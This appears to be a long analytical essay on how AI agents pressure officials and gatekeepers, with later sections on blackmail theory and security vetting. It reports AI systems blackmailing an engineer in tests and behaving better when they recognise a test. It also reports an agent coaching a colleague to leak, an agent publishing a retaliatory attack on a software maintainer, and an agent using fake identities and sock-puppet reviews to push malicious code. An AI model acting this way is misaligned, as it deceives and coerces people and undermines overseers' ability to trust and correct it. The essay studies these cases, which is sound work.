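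They also compare a language model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but may be gentle at home. A model that continues a story about a blackmailing AI may likewise have no lasting wish to blackmail people.

This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about a model's desires, but it matters much less to the person being threatened, because an AI agent with an email account can send a real threat even if it is playing a role. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that such experiments are unrealistic and can encourage role-play, but still finds that they point to concerning behaviour.

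The test's limited options are also less artificial for officials than they look. If an official refuses a request and every appeal fails, the applicant has roughly the two options that Anthropic gave the model. AI has also put pressure on people outside fictional scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent published a personal attack on a real software maintainer to make him reverse a decision.

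### Anthropic's explanation

A later Anthropic study found similar behaviour in models from across the industry. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of the behaviour in the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had gaps.

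Anthropic's researchers now believe that gaps in the model's training in good behaviour were largely responsible for the blackmail. The great majority of that training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model worked as an agent with tools such as email. On this account, when the training did not cover a situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text used in its initial training. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, which in science fiction is often to behave badly.

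There is some evidence for this explanation, which supports the comparison with an actor. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways of correcting Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

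| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Examples that also gave ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |

The researchers produced the examples with reasons by giving a model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to operate transparently. They removed these instructions before using its answers for training. These answers tended to discuss why the tempting action was wrong, whereas earlier answers had often just ignored that action.

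Surprisingly, 10,000 examples of good behaviour achieved little by themselves. A model may learn from them to avoid only one kind of temptation, while an explanation can apply to situations the examples don't cover.

Another set of examples, in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma and had nothing to gain itself, supports this idea. These examples looked very different from the tests, yet they worked as well as the larger set in the table with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

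The model's explanations changed too. In a typical explanation before the training, the model called using the affair an "ethical gray area" and went ahead. Afterwards, the model considered blackmail, rejected it, and accepted that the company had the authority to shut it down.

### What a perfect score can hide

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on these tests. They say that Anthropic has used the new methods on every model it has released since then and has seen improvements. They also warn that the tests cover only particular scenarios and cannot guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

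A perfect score can also be luck. A model that would blackmail someone in 1% of such situations has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without doing it once (0.99¹⁰⁰).

A more serious problem is that developers can train a model on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike that training. The training made the test less useful as a warning without fixing the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore advise against training on this test, though they consider such training sensible for narrow faults.

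A score obtained like this is close to selective truth. The developer could truthfully report that its model never blackmailed anyone in the test, and a safety evaluator could easily conclude too much from that. She should ask whether the training included anything similar to the test, and use some scenarios that the developer has never seen.

A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment that suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate then rose from 0% to about 7%. That is far below 84%, so most of the improvement may be real, although the two figures come from different models. But an official who relied on the 0% figure would have been too confident.

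### Coaching a colleague to leak

A model can do well on the blackmail test and still find other ways to work around a refusal. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the perfect score, played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Another AI system played the human colleagues and was instructed never to suggest leaking anything.

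In the story, Anthropic was about to announce that a new model could resist a certain attack on its safeguards even when the attacker supplied 150 examples. Atlas found an older result in which the same model had failed at 15. It raised the problem with the head of evaluations, the team leader and the company's leadership. They replied that they had looked into it and were confident in the published figure, and Atlas accepted their decision.

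Then Anthropic released the model, the head of evaluations resigned, and the older result disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the company's systems blocked the message. Atlas could read a channel shared with other AI companies but not post there. In its hidden reasoning, it described a junior researcher called Jenny as "scared but possibly willing to act".

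Atlas sent Jenny a link to the evidence and told her that researchers at other companies were praising the misleading figure. It later warned her that the link might soon stop working and offered her every document it had if she decided to act. It also told her that she was risking her job and that it was not asking her to be a whistleblower. Jenny examined the files herself and eventually asked for help writing a post that would look like an ordinary question about methods. Atlas drafted it, and she posted it in the shared channel.

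Atlas influenced Jenny mainly through selective truth. Within the story, the evidence was genuine and the concern was legitimate. Atlas did not threaten her or offer her a private benefit, and it told her about the risks, but it kept bringing her facts that made posting seem urgent and easy. The post's harmless wording was also mildly deceptive, because it hid her purpose from readers.

This kind of influence is harder to detect than blackmail. A single email can prove a blackmail threat, but most of Atlas's messages look reasonable on their own. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count such coaching. They could count the runs in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company, and found 9 in 260 across 13 models. They had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these figures do not predict how often models would do this in real workplaces.

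An AI system could use the same approach on an oversight body. If an official refused to hear from the hospital's AI system, the system could give one of her staff evidence and a draft memo, and she might mistake the resulting memo for the staff member's independent opinion.

### Why is blackmail wrong?

Telling the engineer's spouse about the affair would usually be lawful, and so would asking the engineer to cancel the replacement. Combining the two, by promising silence if the engineer cancels, is blackmail. *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* (2015) sums up the puzzle as "two legal whites together make a black".

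Berman's *Blackmail* (2011) explains that blackmail is odd because it can be impermissible to threaten an act that is itself permissible. Normally, a person may threaten to do whatever she may do. A customer may threaten to change suppliers because she is free to change them, but she may not threaten to burn down a warehouse.

Berman separates the legal puzzle from the moral one. Exposing a man as gay against his wishes is lawful but morally wrong, so threatening to do it is unsurprisingly wrong too. The legal puzzle is why the law punishes the threat but not the exposure. Telling a wife about her husband's affair may be morally permissible as well as lawful, and if so, it is also unclear why threatening to tell her would be immoral.

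The legal scholar James Lindgren, whose 1984 article popularised the idea that blackmail is a paradox, argued that a blackmailer bargains with someone else's leverage. A threat to expose an affair, for example, works because of what the spouse might do on learning of it. The blackmailer sells the spouse's chance to find out and keeps the payment.

Lindgren's account fits the hospital case well. The system has power over the official because her director would want to know about her undeclared shares. It offers to hide them from the director in exchange for a benefit to itself. Jeffrie Murphy, whose theory Berman also discusses, similarly observed that hiding embarrassing information about public officials often harms citizens' legitimate interests.

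The account is less convincing when nobody else has a good claim to the secret. A standard example is a threat to tell a man's colleagues that he wets his bed. They have no right to know, so the blackmailer does not seem to have taken anything from them. The libertarian writer Walter Block, who would legalise blackmail, makes this kind of objection.

Richard Epstein offered a rival explanation, that blackmail should be a crime because of what it leads to. He imagined a legal company, Blackmail, Inc., that advertised for people's secrets. Its victims would sometimes steal or commit fraud to pay it. The company would also coach them on how to keep deceiving their families or business associates, since an exposed secret would be worth nothing to it.

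Berman replies that many secrets, such as the bedwetter's, involve no fraud. He adds that some people also steal to buy jewellery, but nobody wants to ban its sale for that reason.

Epstein's argument is stronger when the victim is an official. He has to guess how a private victim will raise the money, but what the blackmailer wants from an official is a decision, which can itself harm others. The hospital official would harm patients by lifting a restriction that she believes they need. An AI system that searched every mailbox it could read would also resemble Blackmail, Inc. more than a lone blackmailer does.

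Lindgren better explains how blackmail wrongs the person kept in the dark, and Epstein why it endangers the public. Much of the paradox disappears when the target is an official, since, as Berman points out, a proposal can also be wrong because of what it demands. The system may ask the official to reconsider, but it may not ask her to approve something she considers unsafe in exchange for its silence.

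*The Second Paradox of Blackmail* describes how lawyers call an exchange of money for silence blackmail if the person with the secret proposes it, but commonly treat it as a lawful bribe if the victim does. An official who offers an approval in return for silence is abusing her position whoever proposes the exchange. The difference still matters to investigators, because an AI system could mention that it had seen her messages and wait for her to make an offer, leaving no demand in the log.

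### Blackmail and whistleblowing

A whistleblower passes information to someone who can act on it, while a blackmailer, who may hold the same information, offers to keep it from that person. On Lindgren's account, the whistleblower gives the leverage to the person it belongs to. On Epstein's account, the whistleblower ends a deception that a blackmailer would help to continue.

Some whistleblowers also make conditional threats, such as going to a regulator unless their employer fixes a fault. This differs from blackmail if the demand is to correct the wrong that the information reveals. The table applies this distinction to the hospital official's undeclared shares.

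| What the AI system does | What it is |
|---|---|
| Reports the shares to her director and asks for nothing | Whistleblowing |
| Says it will report them unless she declares them herself | A conditional threat, but for the director's benefit |
| Says it will report them unless she lifts the restriction | Blackmail |
| Reports them because she refused to lift the restriction | Retaliation, though the director still learns the truth |

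The last case is difficult because the report is useful whatever prompted it. The director should investigate the shares, but he should also ask why the system reported them only after she refused. If it regularly reports officials who refuse its requests and ignores similar faults in those who agree, other officials will see that refusing could get them reported, even if the system never threatens them.

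The engineer's affair is different because it had no bearing on whether the company should replace its AI system. Telling managers about it would not have been whistleblowing, even if the model had asked for nothing in return. After the additional training, the model considered telling them but rejected the idea as irrelevant gossip.

Claude Opus 4 also sometimes attempted whistleblowing. Anthropic found that it could take drastic action when users did something seriously wrong and it had command-line access and instructions that encouraged initiative. It locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, quotes the instructions that led it to try to report a falsified drug trial to the US Food and Drug Administration. Those instructions told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience.

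Anthropic thought that such action might be appropriate in principle, but could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. An AI system that reads half of an email exchange could accuse an innocent person, and an accusation sent to a hundred journalists is hard to take back. A mistaken report to one investigator would do less damage, because she could check the records before anyone else heard about it. Blackmail prevents this kind of check, because the threat works only while the secret stays between the blackmailer and the victim.

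## Pressure on gatekeepers: AI agents and two software maintainers

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents pressured real people who had the power to refuse them. Both targets were maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Maintainers decide which changes to accept. Many are volunteers, but they still count as officials in the broad sense because they protect the software's users by rejecting bad code.

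### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make some of the library's code faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand each contribution, and he had reserved this task for people.

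The agent published an attack on Shambaugh within 30 to 40 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki. He describes this in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of which the AI Incident Database republished. The agent had searched his past contributions and the internet for personal information. In about 1,100 words, it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It then linked to the attack from the closed request and told him, as Willison (2026) records, "Judge the code, not the coder."

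It mainly argued that Shambaugh was a hypocrite. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent complained that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, while he had closed its own 36% speed-up without a technical review. The 36% figure matches the timings it gave (from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second).

The comparison left out why Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners. He had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken to make. He wanted beginners to learn on something easy that still mattered, and an AI agent would not benefit from the lesson. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

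The agent apologised, and went on submitting code to other projects.

### How much did a human direct?

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. By his account, which Shambaugh quotes, he told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When it reported a maintainer's comment, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

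The operator said he had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up. He also said, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably leaving out a "not". When the agent told him about the negative reaction, he said it should act more professionally. He kept it running for six days after the attack.

He also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down if it was right, but also not to be an asshole. It did not mention retaliation. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said he did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

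Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Much of his evidence comes from the agent's public activity. He found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack in the eighth hour.

That pattern is good evidence that a human didn't do all the work by hand, but much weaker evidence that no human sent a short instruction after the refusal, since that would have left the same pattern. Daniel Feenberg, a commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reported that the operator had deleted the machine the agent ran on, so nobody is likely to see the prompt now. The claim that no human ordered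 the attack therefore depends largely on the word of the anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down his part.

### Blackmail, retaliation or harsh argument?

Shambaugh wrote that the incident raised serious concerns about AI agents carrying out blackmail threats. This agent had not blackmailed him, and he did not say it had. A blackmailer demands something in exchange for silence. The agent was trying to get matplotlib to accept its code, but it did not warn Shambaugh that a refusal would lead to an attack, and once it had published the post it could no longer offer to stay silent. It also had no secret to reveal, since it built its case mostly from his public contributions.

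Retaliation is harm done to someone because of a decision already made. The agent's second post fits this description well. In it, the agent called the attack a "counterattack" and listed "Fight back" among the lessons learned.

Some of the attack was harsh argument, which officials have to put up with. One way to isolate that argument is to delete everything about Shambaugh's character. This leaves a measured speed-up and the opinion that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. Many programmers would agree. The claims about his insecurity had no bearing on the code, and the agent had no way of knowing whether they were true. The agent also told him that he was "better than this", which is an appeal to guilt, one of the manipulative cues in the Google DeepMind study.

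Retaliation is harder to distinguish from coercion when the agent is likely to make more requests. The second post ended by listing the agent's next steps, which were to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers if the "gatekeeping" continued, and document future incidents. Appealing to colleagues is proper, but a promise to document future refusals comes close to a threat when the agent has just published a personal attack over one.

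A public attack on one maintainer can also influence others whom the agent has never contacted, and who therefore have no threat to report. Suppose an attack would harm a maintainer by 5, and she thinks refusing carries a 1% chance of one. Avoiding that risk is worth 0.05 to her. If she reads about Shambaugh and raises her estimate to 20%, avoiding it is worth 1. That is enough to change her decision if her sum for approving was −0.5, but not enough to change the decision of the hospital official, whose sum was −6.

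The agent would have moved closer to blackmail if it had offered to delete the post in return for a second look at its code. The damaging claims would already have been public, but the harm would have continued until Shambaugh gave in.

An investor in a security vendor told TechCrunch in January 2026 that a company's AI agent had threatened an employee with his own emails, but the claim remains unverified.

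Shambaugh worries that an agent could also threaten people with made-up accusations, supported by AI-generated pictures. Threats like this used to be weak because the blackmailer had no evidence. If convincing evidence is easy to fake, blackmail can work on an official with nothing to hide. Such a threat would combine coercion of the official with deception of anyone who sees the pictures.

### False identities in a government test

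The second incident began at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an oversight body that also supported the experiments with elite debaters. AISI tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It gives an agent a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data, and lets the agent work alone over many steps. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 such tests on seven models.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

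In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have wrongly believed was part of the challenge. It researched the project's two maintainers and invented several identities to win their approval. It proposed the code from one account and wrote to both maintainers under false names. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the case from AISI's technical report.

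A maintainer refused to approve the code. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI treated this as a serious incident, although it found no evidence of real-world harm. Some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. For instance, one outsider was suspicious of the code and ran it on an isolated system, and the agent briefly gained access to that system. AISI also said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

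The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions involved Mythos 5, or 21% of the 43 runs with that model. That rate is a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Given those choices, Willison found it entirely unsurprising that they attacked real targets. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. Anthropic's simulated blackmail test deliberately left the model no honest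 way to reach its goal, and AISI seems to have done something similar by accident. But the faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI does not know how far the agent understood that the people were real. This matters more for judging what the model might do in ordinary use than for deciding whether the agent used deception. According to the summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to post the second account's review a few minutes after its own reply so that the review would look independent. It was trying to create a false belief, whoever it thought the reader was. The evidence of deliberate deception is much weaker in the matplotlib case. Shambaugh says the attack presented invented details as facts, but language models often make things up without any sign of a plan to mislead.

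The table classifies the main acts in both incidents.

| Incident | What the agent did | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Reported a 36% speed-up and asked the project to accept the change | Truthful argument, if the measurement was right |
| Matplotlib | Compared the speed-up with Shambaugh's and left out why he had reserved the task | Selective truth |
| Matplotlib | Published claims about his motives and character | Retaliation, with some manipulation |
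| Matplotlib | Said that it would document future refusals | Close to coercion |
| AISI test | Wrote to maintainers under false names | Deception |
| AISI test | Denied that the code was malicious | Deception |
| AISI test | Endorsed its own code from a second account | Deception |
| AISI test | Edited its earlier activity to look harmless | Deception |

Neither agent offered a bribe. The institute says the AISI agent used its false identities "to pressure" the maintainer, but the institute's published report describes no threat. The agent seems to have applied pressure by making it look as if other people had checked the code and wanted it.

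### Why neither maintainer gave way

Matplotlib's written policy made the refusal easy. Shambaugh did not have to decide whether the code was good, so a more persuasive case for it would not have helped the agent. The agent blamed the decision on his insecurity, but he was applying the project's rule and did not have to defend a personal preference. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* also asks for "authentic engagement", but that phrase alone would have left a maintainer with more to argue about.

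AISI has not said whether the other project had a similar policy. A rule against AI contributions might not have helped there, because the agent posed as a human. The code was stopped because someone read it and recognised what it did.

Other people helped in both cases. The other matplotlib maintainers locked the discussion to project members and publicly reaffirmed the rule, according to Particle News' *Matplotlib maintainers rebuff AI agent*. To isolate Shambaugh, an agent would have had to win over the whole team. In the AISI case, an outsider's suspicion gave the maintainers reason to be cautious. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the incident led security specialists to warn about approvals that depend on one person's judgement.

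But the AISI agent tried to exploit the same safeguard by supplying the second opinion itself. A second reviewer protects a gatekeeper only if the gatekeeper knows who the reviewer is. An agency that invites public comments has the same problem, since one AI system could submit 500 comments, each under a different name.

Public records also protected Shambaugh. Anyone who doubted the agent's version could read the exchange, in which he had given his reason. Reactions seem to have depended heavily on whether people saw it. About a quarter of the comments he came across sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. On the closed request, where the whole exchange was visible, the agent's comment received seven thumbs up and 245 thumbs down. The difference is large, though the two groups are not strictly comparable because Matplotlib's community probably cast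 many of those votes. Records help less if the applicant can rewrite them, as the AISI agent tried to do.

Shambaugh could also answer openly. He spent hours that same day drafting his first post, before the agent's version could spread unopposed. He considers himself unusually well prepared, because he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had removed his personal information from the companies that sell it. Even so, he could not control how the story was reported. The technology site Ars Technica covered it in an article that attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. The site later withdrew the article and admitted the error.

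These two refusals offer little reassurance. Shambaugh faced a clumsy attack over a trivial change, from an agent that had found nothing damaging about him. The other maintainer had a public warning to rely on. People also hear about such cases mostly when the gatekeeper notices the manipulation. If a false reviewer had talked some other maintainer into accepting harmful code, that maintainer might still think the review was genuine.

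### Volunteers and public officials

A maintainer's decision can affect as many people as a regulator's. *An Obvious Statement About Open Source* (Neugebauer, 2024) calls maintainers stewards of vital digital infrastructure and describes a 2024 case as the first known use of a maintainer's burnout as a weapon. An AI agent can keep writing to maintainers and officials all night. Tiredness is probably a greater danger for volunteer maintainers than for officials, because volunteers review code in their spare time and may have nobody to take over, but a small agency with one software specialist is not much better off.

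Volunteers are freer to refuse than public agencies are. Matplotlib can turn away a whole class of contributors to save its reviewers' time, and Shambaugh can stop reading whenever he likes. An agency often has to consider what applicants send and give reasons for its decision. But Matplotlib's rule allows code that an AI helped to write if a person understands the change and can answer for it, and an agency could ask the same of anyone who submits an AI system's request.

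Public officials are often less free to reply. A judge generally cannot publish a blog post about a case she is still deciding, and an inspector may have to keep an applicant's data confidential. If an agent attacked the hospital official for refusing to lift the restriction, she might have to stay silent while the attack spread. Her agency would need someone with the authority to reply on her behalf the same day.

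Unlike volunteers, an agency can demand records, impose penalties and call on the police. AISI could stop its agents within an hour because it controlled the machines they ran on. Shambaugh could only close the request and publicly ask whoever ran the agent to contact him. The operator eventually got in touch anonymously, and Shambaugh had to ask him to switch the agent off.

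## Security vetting as a defence against blackmail

The AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had found nothing damaging about him. Gatekeepers with debts, affairs or relatives abroad would be easier to threaten. The US government looks for such weaknesses before it trusts people with secrets. Its security-clearance system exists partly to keep outsiders from buying or blackmailing officials, and covers about 3.7 million people, according to the trade handbook *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026).

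### Debt, foreign ties and secrets

The director of national intelligence sets the rules for clearances as Security Executive Agent. The current rules are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the 2026 handbook still treats as the standard. The guidelines have 13 headings, including allegiance and alcohol. The adjudicators who decide each case must weigh a person's whole history and resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

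The table shows how the guidelines treat the weaknesses that a briber or blackmailer would look for.

| Subject | Why it is a concern | What counts in the person's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Someone short of money may break the law to get it | Illness, divorce or job loss caused the debt, and she is repaying it |
| Unexplained wealth | It may come from crime, including espionage | The money has a legal source |
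| Foreign ties | A relative or business abroad may give someone a hold over her | The contact is casual, or she promptly reported any foreign requests or threats |
| Concealed conduct | Exposure could damage her personal or professional standing | She corrected the record before anyone confronted her, or made herself less vulnerable |

Under these rules, an official who owes $40,000 after surgery and repays some of it each month may well keep her clearance. An official who owes the same amount from gambling and has hidden it from her family is much more likely to lose hers.

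Disclosing a problem counts in a person's favour partly because it is evidence of honesty. It also removes a blackmailer's threat to tell the person's employer, who already knows. Lying to investigators will normally disqualify someone, even if what they lied about would not have. Adjudicators can also approve someone with a warning or conditions, which gives people with minor problems less reason to hide them.

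### Why confession can defeat a threat

In the hospital example, again with invented numbers, approving the request is worth −6 to the official. The AI system threatens to reveal her undeclared shares, which makes refusing worth −7, so she approves. If her agency lets her confess and keep her job, she still faces a reprimand and some embarrassment, but refusing is then worth −2, so she refuses.

She will prefer confessing as long as the expected harm is below 6, so the agency doesn't have to make confession painless. But she has to be able to predict how it will treat her. If she thinks a reprimand (a harm of 2) and dismissal (a harm of 10) are equally likely, the expected harm is 6, and she has no reason to prefer confessing to approving. An agency that is usually lenient but keeps its policy vague may therefore lose officials it would have forgiven.

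Too much leniency would also be a mistake, because an official who can always confess later has less reason to declare her shares in the first place. The guidelines deal with this by giving credit for correcting a concealment promptly and before "being confronted with the facts". That wording could deny credit to a blackmail victim, since the blackmailer has just confronted her with them. An oversight body that copied the rule should say that a blackmailer's message doesn't count as being confronted, as long as she reports it promptly.

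### Reporting duties and continuous vetting

People with clearances also have to report changes in their lives. The Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017) requires all of them to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts. People with access to Secret information must also report arrests, bankruptcy and debts more than 120 days overdue. At the Top Secret level, the list includes marriages, foreign bank accounts and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, a threshold that the $15,000 Montesinos paid a Peruvian congressman on film would have exceeded.

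The rules also require people to report colleagues who show unexplained wealth, heavy debt or criminal conduct, because few would report themselves for taking a bribe. These duties are in addition to the financial disclosure that senior officials already make.

The rules require people to report attempted blackmail, but only if its purpose is to obtain classified or other legally protected information. The hospital system's threat is meant to obtain a signature, so the rule would not cover it. Agency heads can add their own requirements, and an agency that approves AI systems could easily require people to report threats meant to influence a decision.

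Until recently, the government waited several years before rechecking most people with security clearances, so debts that someone ran up soon after the first check could go unnoticed for years. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated record checks that alert the agency when something changes. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most background investigations, retired the old periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. By then, 78% of the vetted workforce was in the new system. The council still rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

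Defence contractors' staff must also update their questionnaire every five years, according to Smith's *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026). The trade article *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* reports about 1.13 new alerts requiring action per hundred people each quarter. At that rate, an agency with 200 officials would get about nine a year.

Automated checks work best on problems that leave records, such as arrests and unpaid loans. They are less likely to reveal an affair, or shares held in a cousin's name. Continuous vetting is therefore probably better at finding officials who need money than those with something to hide. The agency still depends on officials to confess what they are hiding.

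### When the rule made the secret dangerous

For decades the US government used the risk of blackmail to justify excluding gay people from government work. A Senate committee argued in 1950 that they were unfit for it, partly because they could not withstand blackmail by Communist agents. In 1953, Executive Order 10450 made "sexual perversion" a ground for removal from federal service, and agencies used it to dismiss gay employees, according to *Security Clearances* (1995), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. In ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015), State Department officials recall interrogating suspected gay colleagues and then forcing them out.

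Soviet intelligence did use blackmail in some cases. A CIA paper describes how it recruited William Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow in the 1950s, through what the paper calls homosexual compromise. The paper also describes Raymond DeChamplain, a US Air Force sergeant arrested in Bangkok in 1971 as he was about to hand over four Top Secret documents. He said the Soviets had threatened to expose him, among other pressures and inducements.

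But the policy of exclusion gave such threats much of their force, because people could not safely tell their employer the secret that the government had identified as useful to foreign agents. If an agency dismisses anyone who confesses, confessing is no better for an official than being exposed. In the hospital example, the harm of refusing then stays at 7 or more, so the official approves.

AFSA's *Clearances and Closets* describes a gay diplomat who answered the security office's questions candidly in 1984 to prove that nobody could blackmail him. Others had advised him never to be forthcoming with the office about sex. The government cancelled his posting to Cape Town, and six weeks after the interview he received a letter proposing to end his appointment. Colleagues who heard about this would have learned not to be candid with the office.

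The Defense Department later tried to remove the secret that made blackmail possible. Under its rules, a gay applicant could lose a clearance unless his family members and coworkers knew that he was gay. This reduced the scope for blackmail, but only by making applicants disclose what a blackmailer would have threatened to reveal. The department planned to drop the requirement in 1995.

*Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991), a study for the Defense Department, found few data to support the belief that being gay made people unreliable or disloyal. Sarbin noted that officials, without systematic data, had generalised from anecdotes. The report concluded that gay people were no greater a security risk than anyone else, provided that they could safely disclose their homosexuality. Sarbin had told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that "having a personal secret is what makes one vulnerable."

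GAO found no clear link between sexual orientation and espionage. It also looked at 16 pre-1991 complaints from people who believed their orientation had affected their clearance. Agencies had revoked eight of the clearances, and GAO concluded that the reason appeared to be concealment, not orientation itself. But an employee who had seen what happened to people who were open would still have had reason to conceal their orientation. GAO found no clearance denied because of sexual orientation after 1991, though it had chosen its cases by judgement and acknowledged that some people might not have wanted to come forward.

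Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in August 1995, barred discrimination based on sexual orientation in granting access to classified information. The current guidelines repeat the ban. Adjudicators may still ask whether someone's sexual behaviour exposes them to coercion, but may not infer such a risk from sexual orientation alone.

A similar change is happening on a smaller scale at the FBI. Scripps News' *FBI to consider some applicants with history of prostitution under new hiring* (2026) reports that the bureau will consider some applicants' past encounters with prostitutes in context instead of automatically disqualifying them. There may be good reasons to reject such applicants, but automatic rejection also means that anyone who hides this history and gets hired has a secret that could be used to blackmail them.

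### The 2015 breach

Security vetting collects sensitive information about millions of people, which blackmailers could use if the records were stolen. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most federal background investigations, announced that hackers had stolen background records on about 21.5 million people. Most had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million or so were mainly applicants' spouses and partners. The records included questionnaires covering finances, foreign contacts, drug use and mental-health treatment, and some contained notes from investigators' interviews.

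The stolen files were less useful for threatening people's jobs than they might appear. If an official had admitted an affair on her form and still received her clearance, the thief could not frighten her by threatening to tell the agency, but he could threaten to tell her husband. Disclosure to an employer protects an official only against harm the employer would do. The files could also help a foreign service or a capable AI system choose whom to approach, by showing who had debts and who had a brother in a country where that service could reach him.

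Agencies should still ask about matters such as debt, because an official who has never told anyone about her debts is easier to threaten than one whose agency knows. But an agency can ask for less, delete details once it has made its decision, and keep the most sensitive interview notes off networked systems. The Performance Accountability Council, however, is consolidating vetting records into a single repository, which should speed up investigations but also means that one successful intrusion could expose more.

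### Who vets the people who oversee AI?

The guidelines apply to people who need classified information or hold a "sensitive position", meaning one whose holder could do material harm to national security. Overseeing AI does not by itself put someone in either group. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon will probably need a clearance. A state official who reviews hiring software probably won't, nor will an auditor hired by a developer to inspect its unclassified systems. The hospital official would probably be outside the system too.

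The guidelines also exclude some of the most powerful officials from vetting: the president, the vice-president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges whom the president appoints. Excluding legislators and judges makes sense, because an executive that investigated them would hold files on the people who are supposed to check its power. Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service, collected such material on the country's politicians.

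In job advertisements, the UK's AI Security Institute has required a basic security check and preferred candidates eligible for a further counter-terrorist check. This vetting is lighter than the American process for Top Secret access, and it isn't mainly meant to find out whether an AI developer or its system has a hold over an evaluator.

US agencies could extend vetting without a new law. The definition of a sensitive position doesn't require access to classified information, so an agency could argue that an official who approves the release of a dangerous model meets it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, sets the clearance rules and also chairs the White House Super Intelligence Force, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. He is therefore well placed to link vetting to the Force's work.

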